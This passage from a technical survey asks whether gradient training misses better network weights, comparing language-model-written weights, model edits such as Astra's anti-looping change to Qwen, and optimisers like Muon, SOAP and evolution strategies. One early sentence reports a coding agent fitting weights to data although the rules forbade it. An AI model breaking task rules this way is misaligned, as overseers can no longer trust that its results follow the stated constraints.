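If the winner of a contest to build the smallest transformer that can add has weights set by hand, it shows that a very small architecture can represent addition. It is evidence that the optimiser misses such solutions only if people have also trained that architecture, with many random starts and a reasonable budget, and failed. Otherwise the contest compares architectures as much as ways of finding weights.

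Networks with hand-set weights also need careful checking. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* cites an experiment by Singh (2026) in which a coding agent chose all the weights of small transformers for ten algorithmic tasks. Some solutions were lookup tables, and the agent sometimes fitted weights to data although the rules forbade it.

### Games that no one had published

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* gives a better comparison than Breakout because its 20 games had never been published and its networks had to play new levels. The language models received each game's source code but not the test levels. They had to set the 57,289 weights of a fixed network, and could revise them up to three times after seeing its results on the levels they knew.

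| Source of the weights or program | Success on new levels |
|---|---|
| Weights that Astra wrote | 56% |
| Weights from training on the known levels | at most 11% |
| Weights from training that included the new levels | 90% |
| Python programs by the four strongest language models | 97–100% |

The gap on new levels in the second row is estimation error rather than a failure of training. The best of these trained networks solved 95% of the starting positions they had trained on, so the optimiser had fitted the training data well. However, the trained networks had seen only 15 to 30 starting positions per game, whereas the language models had read the rules. The third row shows that the architecture can do much better than Astra's weights, and that gradient-based training can find better weights when it has the right examples.

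The trained networks that reached 90% success still hadn't quite learned the intended rule. When the games' colours were swapped, their success rate fell to 26%, while that of Astra's weights did not fall. Astra could infer from the source code that colours have no fixed meaning in these games, but the other networks were trained on only certain sets of colours.

The clearest optimisation failure came from a further experiment in which the language models also designed the architecture. Astra's own networks solved about 90% of the new levels. The same architectures, trained on the known levels from ordinary random weights, solved 1%. Many of them had no gradient at the start, and others diverged. Overfitting can't explain this, because these networks hardly learned anything.

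Each training run lasted at most six hours, so a longer run or better starting weights might do better. The architectures are also unusual because Astra built them from on/off logic for weights that it intended to set itself, whereas people choose architectures partly because they train well. The result shows that an architecture can be excellent with the right weights and still be almost untrainable, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in architectures that people train.

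### One training update ruins most written networks

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* tested whether a little PPO training could turn written weights into something better than either method finds alone. The 18 written networks solved 51% of new levels on average, but success was only 4% at the first check after training began. A random change of the same size reduced success to 6%, so the damage comes from the size of the step rather than its direction.

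The networks are very sensitive to small changes in their weights. Random noise of about one ten-millionth of the typical weight size in each layer cut success from 51% to 31%, and noise of one ten-thousandth cut it to 5%. About 97% of the weights are exactly zero, so noise adds weak connections where there were none. When noise was added only to the nonzero weights, success at the lowest noise level was 45%. The fixed network also repeats one of its layers 128 times per move, which probably makes it more sensitive, because an error that grew by 10% at each repetition would end up almost 200,000 times as large.

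When asked, two of three language models could write weights that withstood about 10,000 times more noise. But PPO's first update was also 10 to 100 times larger on these weights, and it still removed most of their success. Gradient descent with very small steps did less harm, though success still fell from 50% to 22–25%.

An optimiser with ordinary step sizes would pass over a solution this narrow or quickly leave it, even if its path led there. Abudy and colleagues started recurrent networks from perfect weights, and these also drifted away, but because the objective favoured other weights. Here the written weights can be better by the training objective too, and the optimiser's steps are too large to stay near them.

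Written weights can be combined with trained ones if training leaves the written part unchanged. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a language model in which a program written by another language model fills large tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. Gradient descent then trains a network of 103 million weights that reads the tables but can't change them. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, was 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model of matched size without tables. Because the tables are an addition to the architecture, this comparison doesn't test whether training finds the best weights for a fixed one.

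### Tasks without an exact rule

Writing weights directly works well when someone can state exactly what the network should compute. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, asked Astra to construct networks for many small tasks. Astra could use Python and run a network up to 50 times. It passed all 85 instances where the specification determined the answer, but only 19 of the 41 tested on real data it had not seen.

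The difference is clearest for handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier with the same two hidden layers as the Breakout network, again in a single reply and without any images. Its three networks classified 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images correctly. Training the same architecture on 60,000 images gave 96.7%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%. Astra's networks detected strokes and loops and matched them to hand-drawn patterns, which was far more accurate than guessing but less accurate than either method that used data.

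Feedback closes much of this gap. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 set the 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network that classifies digits. It had 50 attempts, and after each one it saw the loss, the accuracy and a table of which digits the network had confused on 10,000 training images. It was not allowed to fit or search for weights automatically. The best run's first attempt classified 71% of the training images correctly, and the three final networks classified 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% of the test images correctly.

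That is about what the optimiser Adam achieves on this network after 50 gradient steps, which is a very short training run, so the comparison doesn't show that the written weights are as good as fully trained ones. All three runs were still improving when they stopped. Each run also used between 22 and 27 of its attempts to measure features of the images, and built its final classifier from the measurements. The weights therefore came partly from data, through a slow process that used no gradients.

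Small tables of data allow a fairer comparison, because a language model can read every row. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, Garrido Merchán (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 tables with 80 to 120 training rows for nine invented problems and asked it to write the weights of a network with eight ReLU units. Claude could not run code. Adam trained the same network on the same rows from 20 random starts.

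On a problem in which the label depends on whether two hidden quantities p and q have the same sign, the written network classified all 120 new rows correctly, while the trained network averaged 96.6%. Claude had noticed that the sign of p times q is the sign of

|p + q| − |p − q|

which takes four ReLU units, two for each absolute value. The difference between the two networks is only about four rows, however. The problem contains some noise, so even the best possible rule would get just 98.8% right on average and would score a perfect 120 out of 120 less than a quarter of the time. With so few training rows, the gap may also be estimation error rather than a failure to minimise the loss.

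Training clearly did better than writing weights on a problem whose target was the sum of three ReLU units. The eight-unit network can compute this target exactly, but it explained only 51% of the variation in new rows with Claude's written weights, compared with 86% with trained weights. Claude had examined one input column at a time, so it missed bends that ran diagonally across both columns. Another language model solved the same problem, so the failure wasn't inherent in writing weights. On a spiral of two classes, Claude's network classified 57.5% correctly, less than a straight-line classifier would, while the best of the fitted methods classified 99.2% correctly.

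Written weights can outperform trained ones when the writer has knowledge that is missing from the training data. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) compared ways of setting the weights of a two-layer transformer to answer four-option school science questions, where guessing gives 25%. Training from random weights on 3,358 questions reached 29.8%, while weights written by Claude Opus 5.5, which saw only ten of the questions, reached 36.1%. Claude already knew a lot of science and stored facts in the weights, whereas 3,358 questions are far too few to teach the subject. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that had trained on large amounts of text before it saw the questions, reached 82.1%. Gradient-based training therefore did much better with enough data, though in a much larger network.

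### Editing a trained network

Astra could also improve networks that had already been trained. One controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a ramp. After training with PPO, the network failed in all 256 test attempts. Astra was given a record of one failure and changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, after which the car succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. Maier notes that this was one edit on one task. The result still shows directly that better weights lay close to the trained ones. PPO may again have failed because of poor data, since it gets no evidence that backing up helps if the car never tries it.

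The most widely discussed result was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million weights. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. To do this, Astra used Python and 50 runs of the model on practice problems and other texts.

The edit raised Qwen's score by reducing repetition, not by improving its mathematics. Before the edit, Qwen tended to repeat the same few lines until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which happened in 93% of its answers to MATH-500. After the edit, 33% reached the limit. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3% for the same reason. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that Qwen already had the ability and that a skilled human researcher could have made the repair.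 As a check, Takehi and colleagues tested Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and Astra raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit works. Astra compared Qwen's internal signals on looping and productive texts and took the average difference as a "loop direction" u, a list of 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1. Certain layers add weighted columns of numbers to the signal. Astra changed some of these columns w according to

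new w = w − α(u·w)u

where u·w measures how far the column pushes the signal towards looping. With α = 1, that push disappears. Astra used α = 6, which reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. The final edit covered 64 columns in each of two layers, which gives 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. A random direction in place of u barely helped.

Finding u took Astra about 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours. Barry replaced the eight-hour step with a linear program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly. The program finds the smallest total change that pushes looping text away from u and barely affects productive text. Barry's edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

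These edits show that better weights for solving mathematics problems lay very close to the ones training had found. They don't show that the optimiser failed, because Qwen's training did not minimise the number of loops on MATH-500. No one reported whether the edit lowered the loss on Qwen's training text, and it may have raised it. Goworek and colleagues also report that the gain shrinks sharply under different sampling settings. The shortfall therefore came mainly from the training objective and the way people ran the model.

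Gradient descent can also find such repairs. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on repairing networks. When the network was itself a language model, none of the five came close to a repair fitted by gradient descent. Gradient descent had an advantage in that comparison, since the fitted repairs could use example prompts that the five models did not have.

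## What better optimisers gain on large models

Nobody has written better weights for a whole language model than training finds, and nobody knows the lowest loss such a model's architecture allows. But if two optimisers train the same architecture on the same text and one reaches a lower loss, the other's loss is above the lowest possible loss by at least the difference.

An optimiser that reaches a lower final loss may be approaching a better function, or approaching the same one faster. It is hard to tell which, because language model training stops when the budget runs out, long before the loss stops falling. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and many of the experiments below use that ratio or a small multiple of it.

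### From gradient to weight change

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. Suppose that the gradient for a matrix of four weights is

[5 4; 4 5] = 4.5·[1 1; 1 1] + 0.5·[1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the two rows. The gradient is a sum of two patterns, one nine times as strong as the other.

AdamW handles every weight separately. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and applies

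new w = w − η·m/√v − ηλw

where the last term is weight decay, which shrinks the weight slightly. At the first step m/√v is 1 for all four weights, so apart from weight decay they all move by the same amount. The update contains only the strong pattern.

Muon handles the matrix as a whole. It replaces the averaged gradient with a matrix in which every pattern has the same strength, in this case

0.5·[1 1; 1 1] + 0.5·[1 −1; −1 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

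To get there, Muon rescales the averaged gradient and then repeats the step

X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

which changes the strengths but not the patterns. With the coefficients that Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, used (3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315), five repetitions turn the strengths 9 and 1 into about 0.70 and 0.75.

SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix. It uses them to find the main patterns in recent gradients, rotates the gradient so that each pattern gets its own coordinate, runs Adam on those coordinates and rotates the result back. In the example, the rotated gradient has entries 9 and 1, and Adam scales both to 1, so the update is the same as Muon's. Over a long run the two differ because SOAP's patterns and scales come from many past gradients. SOAP also needs much more memory,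 storing six million extra numbers for a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, compared with two million for AdamW and one million for Muon.

The Gauss-Newton method takes account of how all the weights interact. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current weights, replaces the loss with a bowl-shaped quadratic, and moves to the bottom of the bowl:

new θ = θ − G⁻¹g

Here θ is the list of all weights, g is the gradient and G now stands for the matrix that describes the bowl's curvature. For example, a "network" with one weight w computes w² and should output 4. At w = 3 it outputs 9 with a slope of 6, so the linear approximation is 9 + 6(w − 3), which equals 4 at w ≈ 2.17. A second step gives w ≈ 2.006, close to the exact answer of 2. For a network with 150 million weights, G would have 22.5 quadrillion entries, too many to write down. In *The Potential of Second-Order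 Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) instead found the approximate bottom of each bowl by running many small steps of Muon on the simplified loss.

### Final losses at the same token budget

Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, trained transformers of three sizes on about 20 tokens per weight. They searched for a good learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser at each size. The losses are for held-out text:

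| Weights | Training tokens | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| 350 million | 7.1 billion | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
| 760 million | 15.5 billion | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |

At the largest size, SOAP's loss is 0.056 lower than AdamW's, a gap more than ten times the variation between runs with different random seeds. The typical probability that the SOAP model assigns to the correct next token is therefore about 6% higher.

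Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured the gain in text instead of loss. For each model size they fitted AdamW's final loss after D tokens with the curve

loss(D) = α·D^(−B) + β

and then read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimiser. If Muon reaches a loss with 10 billion tokens that would take AdamW 13 billion, its speed-up is 1.3. They compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models of 130 to 520 million weights, and no speed-up exceeded 1.4. The largest gains came from optimisers that treat weights as matrices, such as Muon and SOAP. At 1.2 billion weights these gains had shrunk to about 1.1, and the Muon model did no better than the AdamW model on a set of standard benchmarks. A further fit predicted that at 7 billion weights Muon would end slightly behind AdamW.

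That prediction now looks too pessimistic. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) report that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW in tests at NVIDIA, on models with up to 72 billion weights (8 billion active for any one token) and up to 3 trillion training tokens. Benchmark scores were mixed. In the 72-billion-weight model, compared with AdamW, Muon raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8.

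Batch size probably explains part of the disagreement. Khona and colleagues used at least 25 million tokens per step in their main runs, far more than Wen and colleagues. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of text, and AdamW performs badly with fewer steps. When Yu and colleagues raised the batch from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens for their smallest model, AdamW's loss rose from 3.370 to 3.956. With FOAM, their version of SOAP that needs less compute, it rose only from 3.309 to 3.364. AdamW's shortfall at a fixed token budget therefore depends heavily on the number of steps.

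SGD falls much further behind. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares SGD with momentum to Muon on a language model with 1.34 billion weights. After a billion tokens, SGD's loss was 6.22 and Muon's was 3.22, which correspond to perplexities of 503 and 25. The run used less than one token per weight, so SGD might have narrowed the gap with more text. On a 20-layer image classifier, both optimisers reached about 91.5% accuracy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists why Adam and Muon beat SGD on language models as an open question.

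### How much depends on tuning and time

A poorly tuned optimiser can look much worse than it is. Wen and colleagues made training up to twice as fast by changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3. No new optimiser gave as large a gain over a well-tuned AdamW. They conclude that many published claims of a twofold speed-up come from comparing against a weak baseline. At twice its best learning rate, SOAP lost its lead over MARS, a variant of Adam. Comparing loss curves partway through training is also misleading, because the curves can cross when the learning rate falls towards the end.

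Careful studies can still disagree about which optimiser is best. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranks the Adam variants MARS and AdEMAMix first on a model with 720 million weights, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to that study's use of smaller batches in its most thorough tuning, which makes averaging away noise more important, and to learning rates that were too low for the larger model.

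Muon also seems to need more tuning than AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimiser on four small models. For a setting picked at random, the average loss during training was 7.5% above the best setting's for AdamW and 13.7% above it for Muon. With the best of ten random settings, the gaps were only 0.1% and 0.7%. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the same sensitivity when a trained model learns from further examples. AdamW and Muon have nearly identical losses at their best learning rates, but Muon's loss rises quickly when the learning rate goes above its best value.

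The choice of optimiser may also depend on whether training time or the number of tokens is fixed. Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon gave a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 matched pairs of runs on the same data. But on the two language models, AdamW was 3% to 7% ahead in average loss during training when both had equal time. Muon's calculations took over half the training time, partly because the batches were tiny. In Yu and colleagues' runs at 760 million weights, SOAP took 2.31 times as long as AdamW, and Muon took 1.15 times as long. FOAM reached AdamW's final loss in about the same time as AdamW and then went lower, so much of SOAP's extra time is avoidable.

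### The same function sooner, or a better one

If another optimiser is simply s times as fast as AdamW, its loss after D tokens equals AdamW's after s·D tokens. With the fitted curve, its lead is

α·D^(−B)·(1 − s^(−B))

which shrinks towards zero as D grows. For example, with α = 1, B = 0.3 and s = 1.3, the lead is 0.076 when D = 1 and 0.019 with a hundred times as much text. If the other optimiser is instead heading for a lower limit β, the lead settles at a positive value. The speed-up then grows without bound, because eventually no amount of text lets AdamW catch up.

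*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) describes training a model with 130 million weights on 50 billion tokens, about 19 times the Chinchilla amount. The model used Mamba-2, an architecture that updates a running memory as it reads text. It ended at a loss of 2.8853 with Muon on some of its matrices, and 2.9027 with AdamW alone. The gap narrowed throughout training but did not close. This fits a difference in training speed, though there was only one run for each optimiser.

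Wen and colleagues found that the speed-ups of the matrix-based optimisers grew as the amount of text rose from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount. This would happen if AdamW's loss were heading for a higher limit, but also if the loss curves merely fell at different rates. Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimiser, Kron, ended at similar losses in the longest runs, so these three at least seem to lead to functions of about the same quality.

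### What near-exact curvature adds

Muon and SOAP work on one matrix at a time and only approximate the curvature of the loss. Abreu and colleagues used Gauss-Newton to find out how many extra training steps this causes. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights on web text and counted the steps needed to reach a loss of 3.25, using batches so large that making them larger no longer helped. SOAP took 292 steps and Gauss-Newton took 54. A version of Gauss-Newton that ignored interactions between layers took 78, so most of the gain comes from estimating the curvature within each layer more accurately.

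A run with few steps can still use a lot of text. At 240 million tokens per batch, 54 steps use about 13 billion tokens, over four times the amount the Chinchilla scaling rule recommends for this model. When Abreu and colleagues fixed the budget at 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP reached similar losses with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton reached a lower loss only with larger batches. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of text with batches of 1.2 million tokens.

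Gauss-Newton therefore saves steps, which matters to people who can spread a large batch over many machines, but this experiment gives no sign that it finds a better function. The experiment's design made finding one unlikely. Muon computes each Gauss-Newton step, so Abreu and colleagues treat the result of ordinary small-batch Muon training as the best their method could achieve. Every run also started from weights that AdamW had already partly trained.

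### Different solutions from different optimisers

An optimiser may change more than the final loss. Pascanu and colleagues also trained a small network on the digits of MNIST two classes at a time. It lost much more of its accuracy on earlier digits with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. The Shampoo network's internal signals for different digits were also less alike than the Adam network's. However, the networks were tiny and were not compared at equal loss.

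Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of optimiser changes a language model. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models pretrained with different optimisers differ in their weights and internal signals, and that a model forgets less in later training if that training uses the same optimiser as pretraining. However, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models trained with AdamW and Muon represent numbers with nearly identical repeating patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

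*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares models with 1.2 billion weights after pretraining on eight times the Chinchilla amount of data and further training on examples. The model pretrained with Muon solved up to 33.8% of school mathematics problems, and the one pretrained with AdamW up to 27.8%. On programming problems, the best scores were 23.4% and 18.3%. These gaps are larger than the small differences in loss would suggest. Wen and colleagues saw no such benefit at this size, but they used different benchmarks and didn't train their models further before testing, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

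### Averaging the weights of several models

A better setting of the weights sometimes lies between the ones that training has found. Suppose that several copies of one pretrained model are trained further separately and end up around the same minimum, each off by a random amount. If a weight at distance w from the minimum adds h·w²/2 to the loss, averaging the weights of k copies divides the typical squared distance, and therefore the excess loss, by k. If the averaged model has a lower loss than every copy, then each run missed a better function that its architecture can compute.

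This works only if the copies share a basin. That is plausible because they all begin at the same point, unlike networks trained from different random starts. Pascanu and colleagues cite evidence that one can mix the weights of models trained on different rewards without lowering their average performance. This supports a shared basin, but a mixture that only matches the models it was made from does not show that their training missed a better function.

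### Search without backpropagation

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion of them without computing a gradient by backpropagation. Their method, an evolution strategy, repeats four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise εₙ to all the weights of each.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions and record its score.
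3. Rescale the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives Zₙ.
4. Add α·(1/30)·Σ Zₙεₙ to the original weights, where α is the learning rate.

The update moves towards noise that raised the score and away from noise that lowered it. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They compared it with PPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question against each other:

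| Model | Before training | Better of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy also beat reinforcement learning on the other three models tested. It used the same settings for every model, whereas reinforcement learning was tuned separately for each.

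The method saves memory because it doesn't store the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. Its drawback is that it must run 30 altered models on questions before every update, although it can do this in parallel. Qiu and colleagues report that it needed fewer training samples than reinforcement learning.

Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough. When the noise is small, the score changes roughly in proportion to how well the noise lines up with the score's gradient, so the update is a crude estimate of that gradient. In a model with 3 billion weights, the cosine between an estimate from 30 random directions and the true gradient is typically about √(30/3,000,000,000), or 1 in 10,000. Because such a poor estimate still works, helpful changes are probably common around pretrained weights.

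In these experiments, PPO and GRPO missed better weights that another search found. This is weak evidence against gradient-based training in general, because backpropagation had produced the starting weights and reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from sampled answers. Evolution has done less well when exact gradients are available. Qiu and colleagues mention an evolution strategy that approached SGD's performance on an earlier network of three million weights, given a large enough population, and a genetic algorithm that did worse than Adam on 9.5 million weights of a transformer.

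### Why the gains give only a lower bound

Let L* be the lowest loss the architecture allows on new text. AdamW's optimisation error in Yu and colleagues' largest model is

2.847 − L* = (2.847 − 2.791) + (2.791 − L*)

The first bracket is 0.056. The second is SOAP's own optimisation error, which can't be negative because SOAP trained the same architecture. AdamW therefore fell short by at least 0.056 at this budget. By the same argument, SGD fell short by at least 3.0 in the comparison with Muon. Neither number is an upper bound on the total shortfall.

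Newer optimisers keep raising the bound. Muon's steps have a nearly fixed size, so they change the weights proportionally less as the weights grow. *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) removes the part of each step that directly lengthens the weights. On models with 160 and 400 million weights, this needed up to about 15% fewer tokens than MuonH, a version of Muon that instead fixes the length of the weights. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a public contest to reach a target loss in the fewest steps. Entrants may change the optimiser and related settings such as the starting weights, but not the data or the model. AI agents in this contest were good at tuning and combining existing methods but poor at inventing new ones.

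The optimisers that trained these language models from scratch all follow gradients from random starting weights, so they may miss the same functions. For example, comparing momentum with Adadelta on Gamst and Walker's sawtooth would have suggested a tiny optimisation error, although both missed the known solution.
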